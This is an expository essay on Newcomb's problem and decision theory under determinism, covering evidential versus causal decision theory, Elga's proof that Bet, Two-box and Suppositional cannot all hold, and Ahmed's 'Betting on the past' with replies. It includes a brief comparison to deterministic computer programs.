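# Newcomb's problem for AI and other agents whose choices were fixed in advance

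## Newcomb's problem and choices that were fixed in advance

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what she believes and wants. The physicist William Newcomb came up with it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969.

You face two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and you keep whatever is inside. Yesterday a predictor examined you and predicted your choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. She is right 99% of the time, about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and you know all of this.

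| | The million is there | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick found that nearly everyone thinks the answer is obvious, but that people split about evenly over what it is. Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0% of professional philosophers chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus.

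Neal lists a few conditions that keep the problem from being explained away. The predictor belongs to the physical world and cannot see the future. You care only about the money from this one episode, so you have no reputation to build for next time. You also have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. Thinking done earlier could affect her prediction, so your reasoning might help to put the money there.

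Most discussions of Newcomb's problem leave open how much yesterday's facts determined your choice today. Those facts may have only given the predictor a good clue, or they may have made any other choice impossible. The second case applies to a person in a deterministic world and to a computer program that runs fixed code. Whether the usual advice still holds for such agents is a harder question than the original puzzle, and answering it requires some additional concepts.

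### Two ways to score an option

A credence is a degree of belief, measured as a probability. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely this afternoon has a credence of 0.7 in rain. A utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. If you would be equally happy with a guaranteed cup of tea or a coin flip between coffee and nothing, then tea has a utility halfway between those of coffee and nothing. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment sets utility equal to dollars for Newcomb's problem.

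An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by a probability. The dispute is about which probability to use. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows why the probability has to depend on the option somehow. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he stays in bed. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely.

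Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the option that is the best evidence of a good outcome. Its probabilities are ordinary conditional ones:

EV(A) = Σ Cr(O | A) × V(O)

Here Cr(O | A) is your credence in outcome O given that you take option A, V(O) is the utility of O, and Σ tells you to sum over the outcomes. In Newcomb's problem this gives:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
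- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Evidential decision theory (EDT) clearly favours one-boxing, and would do so even with a far worse predictor. The philosopher David Lewis, a two-boxer, shows in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that EDT favours one-boxing whenever your credence in the million is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing, so a predictor only needs to be right more than 50.05% of the time.

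Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the option you expect to cause the best outcome, regardless of what choosing it is evidence of. The two theories agree in the student's case, because studying both causes a pass and is evidence of one. They differ when an option is evidence of something it does not cause. If you toss a coin of unknown bias and get heads, you have some evidence that the next toss will also land heads, but the first toss does not affect the second.

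Causal decision theorists usually capture "bringing about" with counterfactuals, statements of what would happen if something were the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Suzy, who shatters a window by throwing a rock at it. If she hadn't thrown the rock, the window would have stayed whole, so her throw made the difference. If Billy, standing nearby, hadn't tied his shoes, the window would still have shattered. Lewis thought that one-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem relied on different kinds of conditional. One-boxers use an indicative that seems true, "If I take one box, I will be a millionaire." Two-boxers use a counterfactual that also seems true, "If I took only one box, I would be $1,000 poorer than I will be after taking both."

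In Lewis's version of CDT, counterfactuals come bundled into dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a full statement of how the things you care about depend on what you do. Say you have a headache and a tablet. On one hypothesis the headache goes if you take the tablet and stays if you don't. On another it goes either way, and on a third it stays either way. You don't know which of these is true, so you work out how well each option does under each hypothesis and weight the results by your credences:

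U(A) = Σ Cr(K) × u(A & K)

K ranges over the dependency hypotheses, and u(A & K) is the utility of what A would lead to if K were true. The formula uses your unconditional credence in K rather than your credence in K given A, and its whole disagreement with EDT comes from that difference.

In Newcomb's problem there are two dependency hypotheses, which Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, write out as pairs of counterfactuals. Either you would get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 by taking both, or you would get nothing by taking one and $1,000 by taking both. These are the two columns of the table above. Let p be your credence that the million is there:

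- One box: p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 0 = 1,000,000p
- Both boxes: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = 1,000,000p + 1,000

The expected payoff from two-boxing is exactly 1,000 higher, whatever the value of p. The calculation doesn't use the predictor's 99% record. Two-boxers think it is right to leave this out, but one-boxers find the omission hard to accept.

### The dominance argument

You can also reach the two-boxer's conclusion without any probabilities. One option dominates another if it does better in every state that might obtain. The conditions below follow the ones that Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, lays down for reasoning of this kind:

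1. You are certain that nothing you do now has any influence on whether the million is in the opaque box.
2. If the million is there, you prefer taking both boxes to taking one ($1,001,000 against $1,000,000).
3. If the million is not there, you still prefer taking both ($1,000 against $0).
4. If you are certain that you have no influence over which of two states obtains, and you prefer the same option in each, you should choose that option.
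5. So you should take both boxes.

The student in bed reasoned the same way, but his argument failed because he had influence over whether he passed. Newcomb's problem rules out such influence by stipulation, since the predictor finished her work yesterday.

Kment also gives an argument that goes back to Nozick. Suppose you could look inside the opaque box before choosing. You would take both boxes whether you saw a million or nothing. So you already know what you would do if you were better informed, and it seems odd to do anything else merely because you can't see in.

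One-boxers can grant premises 2 and 3, which come straight from the table. A committed evidentialist rejects premise 4, arguing that your own choice is evidence about which state obtains and that you shouldn't ignore evidence. That dispute is about rationality in general. But if yesterday's facts have already settled your choice, even people who like the argument have a new worry about what they are comparing when they compare the two rows.

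### When the past settles the choice

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every time. Eclipses are the familiar small-scale model. Given where the sun, moon and earth are today, and the laws of motion, astronomers can calculate when the next eclipse will come, and they can run the same calculation backwards to date one that some ancient chronicler saw. A deterministic world is like that in every detail, including what people decide. (The looser definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* runs only forwards in time. Elga's runs both ways.)

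Now suppose that you live in a deterministic world and are in fact going to take one box. Take the complete state of the world at some moment in 1900. That state and the laws together entail that you take one box today. What would have happened if you had taken both? As Kment points out, no possible world has the same past, the same laws and a different choice. Something has to give, and there are three candidates:

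- The past is different. The laws hold without exception, and the world in 1900 was in some other state, perhaps one that differs only in the positions of a few particles.
- The laws are different. The past is just as it was until shortly before you choose, and then a small breach of the actual laws lets you reach for the second box. Lewis called such a breach a "miracle", and most causal decision theorists who work with counterfactuals have followed him.
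- Nothing is different. Then you are supposing something impossible, and it is unclear what would follow from it.

The case for two-boxing depends on whether the imagined alternative changes the laws or the past. Two-boxing looks better because, in that alternative, the opaque box holds whatever it actually holds. A miracle just before the choice guarantees this because it leaves yesterday unchanged, but then you get the extra $1,000 only in a world where the actual laws fail. If you keep the laws and change the past instead, you need some further reason to think that the predictor would have examined the same sort of person and filled the box in the same way. There may be one, since the changes to the past could be too small for her to notice, but the fact that yesterday is over is no longer enough to show that the contents would be the same.

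Most decisions don't raise this problem. Sandgren and Williamson point out that someone who believes in determinism typically accepts that some of the outcomes she is weighing would require a violation of the laws of nature, but doesn't know which ones. So she can reason about lunch or a roulette wheel in the normal way. The problem arises when what she cares about is tied to the past or the laws in a way that lets her tell which outcomes are impossible. Elga adapted two such cases from the philosopher Arif Ahmed and used them to prove that three principles attractive to causal decision theorists cannot all be true.

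This problem differs from the old one about free will. Kment stays neutral on whether determinism leaves people free. Either way, people deliberate, and their deliberation is part of how the past produces the choice. Neal likewise asks only that participants be free in the everyday sense, which doesn't require indeterminism.

A computer program can be in the same position even if the world is full of chance. Suppose a program reads a description of Newcomb's problem, draws no random numbers and returns "one box". Its code and input fix what it returns, much as the state in 1900 and the laws fix what you do. If it had returned "both boxes", either its code or its input would have been different, which corresponds to a different past, or the processor would have made an error and broken the rules it normally follows, which corresponds to a miracle. To suppose that it returns "both boxes" with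 the same code, the same input and a processor that works correctly is to suppose a contradiction, rather like supposing that 7 × 8 is 54. The comparison is loose in one respect, because a processor fault, unlike a miracle, obeys the laws of physics.

The main difference is practical, because a predictor can read a program's code or run a copy of it, but nobody can write down the state of the world in 1900. Neal's conditions exclude AI systems from the standard problem. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* instead represents every decision-maker as a computational process, and under its theory one-boxing is the right choice.

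### The best disposition and the best act

Two questions are easy to confuse here: which disposition is best to have, and which act is rational once the contents of the boxes are fixed. A disposition is what an agent is set up in advance to do in a given situation.

There is little disagreement about which disposition is better to have. People disposed to take one box mostly leave with a million, and people disposed to take both mostly leave with a thousand. Suppose that a week before the predictor examines you, you could take a pill that makes you a one-boxer or a pill that makes you a two-boxer, and that the predictor stays 99% accurate. Your choice of pill would causally affect the prediction, so CDT assigns an expected value of 990,000 to the one-boxing pill and 11,000 to the two-boxing pill. EDT assigns the same values to the acts of one-boxing and two-boxing. A programmer who writes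 the code before the predictor inspects it faces the same choice.

Causal decision theorists can accept all of this and still two-box. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on causal decision theory, their position is that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing itself is irrational. Similarly, a shopkeeper known for chasing thieves whatever the danger will lose less stock, but it may still be foolish to chase one who has a knife.

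One-boxers reply by asking why two-boxers aren't rich if they're so smart, a taunt that gave Lewis his title. He answered that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. There was no million to be had when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He preferred to say that the predictor pre-rewards irrationality, since the reward comes first and the irrational act doesn't cause it.

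Lewis conceded that this would not persuade a one-boxer. In his argument for the concession, a predictor instead announces that she will leave a million only for people she expects to make the choice that is irrational according to EDT. Her announcement makes that choice strong evidence that the million is there, so EDT now recommends it. The same choice would then be both rational and irrational according to EDT, which is impossible, so there can be no such predictor. A one-boxer therefore need not accept that a predictor could openly set out to make rational people poor, and Lewis called the result a standoff.

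A person can at least seem to act against their disposition. You might arrive as a convinced one-boxer, think again in front of the boxes and take both, and Neal makes the freedom to reconsider one of the conditions of the problem. In a deterministic world the past would have determined your second thoughts too, but you would still have them. A program with fixed code and input can't depart from its disposition in this way. If its code returns "one box" on this input, it takes one box, and any reconsidering it does is part of the code that the predictor could have read. A causal decision theorist who praises the programmer for writing that code must then say that the program picks the worse option by running it correctly.

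## Why Bet, Two-box and Suppositional cannot all be true

Elga's 2022 paper in *Analysis* starts from two questions. Suppose you care only about speaking the truth, you are confident that some deterministic theory is true, and someone asks you whether it is. Must you answer yes? Now suppose you face a problem in which, as in Newcomb's, one option causally dominates the other. Must you take it? A causal decision theorist will want to say yes to both. The first yes seems obvious even without a decision theory, and the second is close to the core of CDT. Elga is a causal decision theorist too, but he proves that no "suppositional" decision theory allows both answers. Nearly every well-known decision theory is suppositional, including EDT.

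### Supposition functions

To evaluate an option, you suppose that you take it and ask how things would then stand. There is more than one way to suppose this. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, points out that learning you own a Rolex is evidence that you are rich, whereas buying one makes you poorer.

A supposition function is a rule that turns your credences into the credences you use to evaluate an option, on the supposition that you take it. Let Cr(X ‖ A), with a double bar, be the credence in X that the rule gives you when you suppose A. Elga asks only two things of such a rule:

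- The new credences obey the laws of probability. None of them is negative, they add up to 1 over any complete set of alternatives, and anything impossible gets 0.
- Option A itself gets 1.

A decision theory is suppositional if it uses one such rule to value every option, and tells you to choose an option with the highest value:

U(A) = Σ Cr(O ‖ A) × V(O)

The theories from the previous section all have this form and differ only in the rule:

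- EDT uses ordinary conditional credence, so Cr(X ‖ A) = Cr(X | A).
- Counterfactual versions of CDT use your credence in a counterfactual, so Cr(X ‖ A) is your credence that X would be true if you took A.
- Versions of CDT that use dependency hypotheses average over them, so Cr(X ‖ A) = Σ Cr(K) × Cr(X | A & K).

In Newcomb's problem, say your unconditional credence that the opaque box contains the million is 0.5. The evidential rule moves it to 0.99 when you suppose that you take one box and to 0.01 when you suppose that you take both. The causal rules leave it at 0.5 in both cases.

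The definition of a suppositional theory is very broad. A theory still meets it if you replace Lewis's counterfactuals with another conditional that has a few undemanding logical properties, or divide up the dependency hypotheses in a new way. But the definition sets two limits that matter for the proof. First, the rule uses only your credences and the option, so its results can't depend on what you want. Second, the rule must be the same for every decision. A theory that divides up the dependency hypotheses differently for different decisions is suppositional only if the resulting credences always come from a single rule.

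### Betting on the laws

Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic regularities, such as those of Newtonian mechanics, are exceptionless laws of nature. Your evidence favours D, so your credence in it is above 1/2. You can raise your hand to endorse D (A1) or keep it down to deny D (A2). You are sure that nothing you do now can affect the laws or the distant past, and you care only about being right.

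| | D is true | D is false |
|---|---|---|
| A1: raise your hand (endorse D) | 1 | 0 |
| A2: keep it down (deny D) | 0 | 1 |

Elga includes the word "exceptionless" to rule out one reply. If a system of laws could hold despite a few violations, a small miracle would not make D false, and a causal decision theorist could let one happen without losing the bet.

Bet is the principle that this situation is possible and that you should endorse D in it. To reject Bet, you have to accept one of two claims with little appeal, that nobody could be in this situation or that someone in it may bet against a theory she believes and can't affect.

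Still, Bet doesn't follow from your high credence in D alone. Fusco points out that a suppositional theory uses your credence in D on the supposition that you endorse it, which could be much lower. If D ruled out anything moving faster than light, and you could endorse D only by raising your hand faster than light, then endorsing it would guarantee that you were wrong. The intuition behind Bet is that supposing you raise your hand at an ordinary speed doesn't lower your credence in D in this way.

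### Newcomb on the past

H is the proposition that the world, at the first moment of 1900, was in a state which, together with D, entails that you raise your hand now. A billiards player can set up the table so that Newton's laws would put the black in the corner pocket, and this is a fact about where the balls are even if Newton's laws are false. Similarly, H can be true while D is false, in which case your hand may go up or stay down.

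In "Newcomb on the past" your options and credences are the same as before, but you want different things. You strongly want H to be true, which is worth M > 0 to you, and you slightly prefer not to raise your hand, which is worth T > 0.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| A1: raise your hand | M | 0 |
| A2: keep it down | M + T | T |

If M is 1,000,000 and T is 1,000, this is the table for Newcomb's problem, with H in place of the million being in the opaque box. The dominance argument still applies, because nothing you do now influences the state of the world in 1900, and you would rather keep your hand down whether or not H is true. Two-box is the principle that this situation is possible and that you should keep your hand down in it.

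The argument for two-boxing does not depend on why anyone would want a million dollars, so it is hard to see how a causal decision theorist could drop it here because the prize is a strange thing to want. Some philosophers nevertheless think this strangeness makes a surprising verdict easier to accept.

Elga's third principle, Suppositional, is that some suppositional theory gets all cases of both kinds right. It may be a theory that nobody has thought of yet.

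You have the same credences in both cases but want different things, so in at least one of them you must be mistaken or ignorant about what you want. To anyone who finds this suspicious, Elga replies that rationality may require you to maximise expected utility even when you don't fully know your own values. Elga also suggests that the credences could range over possibilities that leave your values out, so that you needn't be mistaken about anything. Fusco objects to the shared credences for a different reason, arguing that learning what is at stake can change how likely you think you are to raise your hand.

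### The proof

H and D can each be true or false, which gives four combinations for each option. Two of the eight are impossible:

- You raise your hand, D is true and H is false. If D is true and you raise your hand, then the state of the world in 1900 together with D entailed that you would, and that is what H says.
- You keep your hand down, and D and H are both true. Together they entail that you raise it.

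An impossible combination gets 0 under any supposition function. Call the other six entries a to f:

| Credence on the supposition of | H and D | H, not D | Neither | D, not H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (hand up) | a | b | c | 0 |
| A2 (hand down) | 0 | d | f | e |

Each row adds up to 1, and no entry is negative. Now suppose that Bet, Two-box and Suppositional are all true.

1. In "Betting on the laws", endorsing D pays 1 if D is true, so its value is a. Denying D pays 1 if D is false, so its value is d + f. Bet requires d + f < a.
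2. In "Newcomb on the past", raising your hand pays M if H is true, so its value is M(a + b).
3. Keeping your hand down pays M if H is true and T in any case. Its value is (M + T)d + Te + Tf, which comes to Md + T because d + e + f = 1.
4. Two-box requires M(a + b) < Md + T. Rearranged, this is a + b − d < T/M.
5. This has to hold for all M and T above zero, and T/M can be as close to zero as you like. So a + b − d can't be positive, which means that a ≤ d − b.
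6. Steps 1 and 5 together give d + f < a ≤ d − b, so f + b < 0.

But f and b are credences and can't be negative. So at least one of the three principles is false.

Your credence in D is a on the supposition that you raise your hand, and e on the supposition that you don't. Since d + f = 1 − e, Bet is equivalent to a + e > 1, so D has to be reasonably likely whichever option you suppose. But if D is true, then H is true if you raise your hand and false if you don't. So if D is likely under both options, H is more likely on the supposition that you raise your hand than on the supposition that you don't. Two-box rules this out, because if the prize is big enough, any such difference is a reason to raise your hand.

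Only Step 5 needs "for all M and T". If Two-box covered only the usual million and thousand, a + b − d would need to be less than 0.001, and a theory could avoid the contradiction. Suppose a = 0.5004, b = 0, c = 0.4996, d = 0.5, e = 0.5 and f = 0. The theory then gets both verdicts right, since endorsing D beats denying it by 0.5004 to 0.5, and keeping your hand down beats raising it by 501,000 to 500,400. But if T is 1 instead of 1,000, keeping your hand down is worth 500,001 and raising it is still worth 500,400, so the theory favours raising it.

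A causal decision theorist can't accept that switch, because the dominance argument works just as well for one dollar as for a thousand. She also can't change the entries a to f when the prizes change, because a supposition function doesn't depend on what you want. So the same six numbers must give the right answer for every pair of prizes, and no six numbers can do that and also satisfy Bet.

### The proof with numbers

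Say your credence in D is 0.9, and you think you are equally likely to raise your hand or keep it down whether or not D is true. If D is false, you regard H as a fair coin flip, independent of whether you raise your hand. Your unconditional credence in H is then 0.5.

On the evidential rule, you treat raising your hand as something you have learned. Your credence in D stays at 0.9, and D now implies H, so a = 0.9. The other 0.1 splits evenly, so b = c = 0.05. If you keep your hand down, D instead implies that H is false, so e = 0.9 and d = f = 0.05.

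If you instead hold the past fixed, your credence in H is 0.5 under both options. Half of your 0.9 credence in D belongs to possibilities in which you raise your hand. Supposing that you raise it leaves these unchanged, so a = 0.45. In the other 0.45, the state in 1900 and the laws lead you to keep your hand down. If you suppose that you raise it in those possibilities, with the state in 1900 unchanged, D must fail, by what Lewis would call a miracle, so they move to the "Neither" column. Where D was already false, we assume that it stays false and that H stays as it was. This gives a = 0.45, b = 0.05 and c = 0.5, and the same reasoning for the other option gives d = 0.5, e = 0.45 and f = 0.05.

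| | Endorse D | Deny D | Hand up (M = 1,000,000, T = 1,000) | Hand down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential rule | 0.9 | 0.1 | 950,000 | 51,000 |
| Past held fixed | 0.45 | 0.55 | 500,000 | 501,000 |

The evidential rule satisfies Bet but fails Two-box. Holding the past fixed satisfies Two-box by a margin of exactly T, but it leads you to deny a theory that you are 90% sure of. McNamara (2024), in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, explains how the miracle produces this result. If D is true and you endorse it, you are right. But you would also have been right if you had denied it, because a miracle would then have made D false. So denying D looks at least as good as endorsing it, and strictly better if you have any credence that D would be false whatever you did.

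A more sophisticated way of holding the past fixed won't help. If your credence in H is 0.5 on the supposition of either option, then a can't be more than 0.5, because a is part of your credence in H on the supposition that you raise your hand. And d is exactly 0.5, so d + f is at least 0.5. At best the two options tie, but Bet requires endorsing D to be the better option.

A causal theory can also satisfy Bet by holding the laws fixed and using D and not-D as its dependency hypotheses. In this example it gives the same numbers as the evidential theory, so it fails Two-box by the same margin. Whether supposition is causal or evidential matters less here than whether it holds the past or the laws fixed.

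### Holding the past and the laws fixed together

A causal decision theorist might reply that both of these rules hold too little fixed. Under CDT, you compare your options while holding fixed your credences about anything you can't influence. You are certain that you can't influence either H or D, so the right rule should hold your credences in both fixed.

Elga's second result is that no rule can do this if your credence in D is above 1/2. Call a proposition suppositionally independent of your choice if your credence in it stays the same whichever option you suppose. The proof uses the same six entries:

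1. If H is independent of your choice, then a + b = Cr(H) = d.
2. If D is independent of your choice, then a = Cr(D) = e.
3. The second row adds up to 1, so d + e + f = 1. Putting in a + b for d and a for e gives 2a + b + f = 1.
4. So a = 1/2 − b/2 − f/2, which is at most 1/2. Since a is your credence in D, that credence is at most 1/2.

The clash is easy to see when your credence in D is 0.9. If it stays at 0.9 when you suppose that you raise your hand, your credence in H under that supposition must be at least 0.9. If it stays at 0.9 when you suppose that you don't, your credence in H can be at most 0.1. The threshold of 1/2 is exact, because at a credence of 0.5 in D, setting a = c = d = e = 0.5 and b = f = 0 leaves both D and H at 0.5 under either supposition.

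This second proof doesn't use utilities, so it doesn't depend on what anyone wants or which bets they would take. Nor can the causal decision theorist avoid the result by choosing different dependency hypotheses, because any set of them yields a supposition function. The most obvious candidates, the four combinations of H and D, fail because one of them (D without H) is incompatible with raising your hand, and Cr(X | A & K) is undefined when A and K can't both be true.

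Schwarz (2014), in *Decision-making under determinism*, traces the conflict to a logical feature of control: you can control something that is entailed by things you don't control. In a deterministic world, the distant past and the laws of nature together entail what you do. You control neither of them, yet what you do is supposed to be up to you.

### What the proof adds to earlier arguments

Ahmed had already used his own versions of these cases to argue against CDT. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, he presents an early form of "Betting on the past", a choice between two bets on whether the past determined which bet you take. He works through the mathematics only for Allan Gibbard and William Harper's counterfactual version of CDT, and he relies on Lewis's view that the past would have been the same if you had chosen differently. He then argues briefly that any theory worth calling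 causal decision theory would recommend the same bet, because that bet dominates the other.

Ahmed later extended the attack to several more theories, but a defender could always hope to find one that Ahmed had missed. Elga compares this to a game of whack-a-mole. Elga's proof assumes nothing about how counterfactuals work, or about causation beyond what the two verdicts require, so it covers theories that nobody has formulated yet. Ahmed concludes that CDT is false, whereas Elga leaves open which of the three principles to reject.

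Solomon (2021), in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem*, finds a different fault. If your choice might be predetermined, you have to consider combinations such as taking one box in a state of the world that determines you to take both. These combinations are contradictions, so they have no sensible utility. Yet the reasoning behind two-boxing gives them some probability, because it treats the probability of the state as independent of your choice. The option's expected utility is then undefined. Giving the contradictions a probability of zero makes the expected utilities well defined, but Elga's proof already does this and shows that they still can't deliver both verdicts. Elga credits Solomon with arguments similar to both proofs.

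### Which positions reject which principle

- Bet: causal decision theorists who hold the past fixed and let a miracle break the laws have to reject it. A few philosophers would add that your choice really does influence which laws hold, on the view that laws merely summarise what happens. Another way to reject Bet is to deny that "Betting on the laws" is a genuine decision, an option that Williamson and Sandgren (2023) explore in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*.
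- Two-box: evidential decision theorists reject it, and so do causal decision theorists whose counterfactuals keep the laws and let the past vary. Sandgren and Williamson reject it by leaving impossible outcomes out of the calculation, and Kment does something similar. James Joyce denies that such cases are genuine Newcomb problems, so that the dominance argument doesn't apply.
- Suppositional: Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which compares options within each state of the world, isn't suppositional and agrees with both Bet and Two-box. Other proposals evaluate counterfactuals at impossible worlds, or use different supposition functions for different decisions. McNamara develops a theory of the latter kind, though it sides with the evidentialist in "Betting on the past".

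## The evidential view: two-boxing is the mistake

Evidential decision theorists have the least to give up, because EDT conflicts only with Two-box. An evidentialist raises her hand in "Newcomb on the past", although she knows this has no effect on the year 1900. Ahmed (2021), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, recommends thinking about what your decisions reveal instead of what they cause.

Anyone who already one-boxes in Newcomb's problem will find this easy to accept. To persuade a two-boxer, the evidentialist needs a case where the dominance argument leads to a choice that looks foolish even to people who normally favor the argument. Ahmed designed "Betting on the past" to be such a case.

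### Betting on the past

You can raise your hand or keep it down, and either way you accept a bet on P. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, necessitates that you keep your hand down. You are certain that determinism is true and that nothing you do now affects the past or the laws.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
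| Raise your hand | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

Both options are bets that P is true. Raising your hand stakes $1 to win $10, and keeping it down stakes $10 to win $1, so you get much better odds by raising it. But if you raise it, P is false, because the past and the laws can't have necessitated that you keep it down. If you keep it down, P is true, because in a deterministic world the past and the laws necessitate whatever you do. So you are certain to lose $1 if you raise your hand and to win $1 if you keep it down.

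CDT still recommends raising it. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed derives this from Lewis's view that a different choice would have followed the same past. Whether P is true depends only on the state of the world in 10 million BC and on what our actual laws imply about it, so a small miracle just before you choose would make no difference to P. Your credence in P is therefore the same on the supposition of either option. Kment writes out the values:

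- Raise your hand: 10 × Cr(P) − 1 × (1 − Cr(P)) = 11Cr(P) − 1
- Keep it down: 1 × Cr(P) − 10 × (1 − Cr(P)) = 11Cr(P) − 10

CDT values raising your hand $9 above keeping it down, whatever your credence in P. Suppose you are 99% sure that you will keep your hand down, so that Cr(P) is 0.99. CDT then values raising it at $9.89 and keeping it down at $0.89. Nearly all of the $9.89 comes from the $10 prize, which nobody who raises her hand collects. EDT values raising it at −$1 and keeping it down at $1.

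A bookie could offer these bets to a follower of CDT repeatedly and make a dollar each time. Ahmed also argues that raising your hand is in effect a bet, at 10 to 1, that something will break the laws of nature, even though you are certain that nothing will. If P is true, you could have raised your hand only by a miracle, and you would have won $10. If P is false, you raise it without any miracle and lose $1.

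Ahmed compares two-boxing to a bad bet on tennis. An oracle tells you that Federer will win 95% of his future matches against Nadal, but that Nadal will win every match on clay. If their next match is on clay, you should ignore the 95%. Similarly, CDT ranks your options by how they do across a range of nearby possible worlds, even though you already know how each one does in the actual world, which is the only world where you get paid.

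### Soft determinism

Ahmed's argument fails if someone whose choice was fixed long ago has nothing to decide, because CDT then need not apply to her. He therefore makes the agent a believer in soft determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature determine what you do but you still do it freely. His only assumption about freedom is that if you act freely, CDT should apply to your choice.

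Soft determinism also makes the case harder to dismiss than a Newcomb problem with an infallible predictor, because some of Ahmed's close friends are soft determinists, whereas only a "space cadet", in Richard Jeffrey's phrase, would seriously believe in such a predictor. A causal decision theorist may not mind giving space cadets bad advice. Ahmed also reports that everyone he tried the case on, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred to keep their hand down. The causal decision theorists among them insisted that CDT doesn't really recommend anything else.

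Some causal decision theorists would rather give up soft determinism and deny that a predetermined choice is a decision at all. Ahmed answers that laws involving chance cause the same problem. Let Q be a proposition about the distant past that is 20% likely to be true if you raise your hand and 80% likely if you keep it down. Raising your hand pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 otherwise, while keeping it down pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 otherwise. CDT recommends raising your hand, because that leaves you $2 better off whether or not Q is true. But people who raise their hands lose 20 cents on average, while people who keep them down gain 20 cents.

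This version is much less persuasive. Some people who raise their hands do win $3, so the case is close to a Newcomb problem with a mediocre predictor, and a two-boxer can raise her hand without embarrassment. (Ahmed has a separate argument, which uses a lottery, against treating certainty as special.)

### Objections to the case

Ahmed argues that standard CDT has to count all four outcomes in the table, even though you know that two of them can't happen. Before you decide, you have some credence in P, and CDT uses that credence to weight the $10 you would win by raising your hand if P were true. If you left out the two impossible outcomes, only −$1 for raising your hand and $1 for keeping it down would remain, and CDT would seem to give the sensible answer. But leaving them out means setting the weight on the $10 to zero, which changes the theory. Sandgren and Williamson accept such a change,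 as does Kment, and on their revised theories you should keep your hand down.

Another way to rescue CDT is to say that your hand does affect the past. On the agency theory of causation, which Menzies and Price have defended, causes are means of controlling their effects. One event depends causally on a second if the two stay correlated when a free agent directly controls the second. The correlation between your hand and P passes this test, so CDT would tell you to keep your hand down. Ahmed objects that every action would then affect all the past events that determined it, including those in the distant past, and he doubts that a theory with this consequence is about causation at all. But he admits that it would be dogmatic to rule it out.

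The payment mechanism is a more awkward problem, and the published version of Ahmed's paper, *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*, has a section on it. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, one of his blog posts on Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Schwarz explains that the bookie can't inspect the world of 10 million BC, so he would look at your hand and infer whether P was true. But then your payment depends on your hand, which you control, and even CDT implies that you should keep it down. Ahmed responds by changing the case so that you strongly want P itself to be true and also like raising your hand. The revised case is Elga's "Newcomb on the past" with the two hand positions swapped.

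Schwarz finds a further problem in the phrase "the actual laws". You can't lose a bet that everything is just as it actually is. Yet if you had bet the other way, your bet would have been different, so it seems that you would have won. CDT appears to tell you to bet against a logical truth, but only because "everything is just as it actually is" can express either a triviality or a detailed claim about our particular world. P has a similar ambiguity. If it just means that the past causes you to keep your hand down, you can make it false by raising your hand, and CDT gives the sensible advice. Ahmed needs P to be about particular ancient states and particular laws. People who find the answer obvious may be thinking of the other reading.

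Elga's version avoids both problems, because it names a specific theory D and involves no bookie. But in a cleaned-up case of this kind, Schwarz leans towards raising his hand. He sees P as an old prediction that he can't influence, and he would rather do what he enjoys. So Ahmed can't assume that the agreement he found in seminars and pubs carries over to a version without these problems. Schwarz does share the intuition behind Bet, and he is tempted to say there is no right answer in either case.

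### The better-informed friend

Two-boxers sometimes restate Nozick's argument about looking inside the opaque box by imagining a friend who has already looked and would advise you to take both boxes whatever she saw. Schwarz, in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, finds this argument persuasive and traces it to the general principle that if you would prefer one option to another given every possible answer to some question, you should prefer it before you know the answer. EDT violates this principle in Newcomb's problem, because it recommends taking both boxes if you know whether the million is there, but only the opaque box if you don't.

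Ahmed offers a counterexample. You are a soldier on the eve of a battle, and you can spend your money on armour or on drink. Armour would greatly improve your chances of survival, so you should obviously buy it. Now suppose that a time traveller is about to tell you whether you will survive. Whether she says that you will live or that you will die, armour will then look like a waste of money, so you would buy drink. But if she says nothing, you should still buy armour.

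Schwarz isn't convinced. If you know that you will die and decide to go without armour, you will probably die from a blow that armour would have stopped, so it is hard to be content with the drink. He suspects that people will disagree about the armour much as they disagree about the boxes. If so, the example gives two-boxers no new reason to abandon the principle.

The evidentialist has a better answer when your choice is certainly determined. Suppose your friend knows the whole past and all the laws, and therefore knows that P is true and that you will keep your hand down. To work out how well you would do by raising it, she would have to imagine a change in some fact that she is certain of and that you can't affect. Kment doubts that she can assign any utility to that option, so you can't defer to her on whether it is better. And if she told you "P is true, so raise your hand" and you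 did, you would prove her wrong about P.

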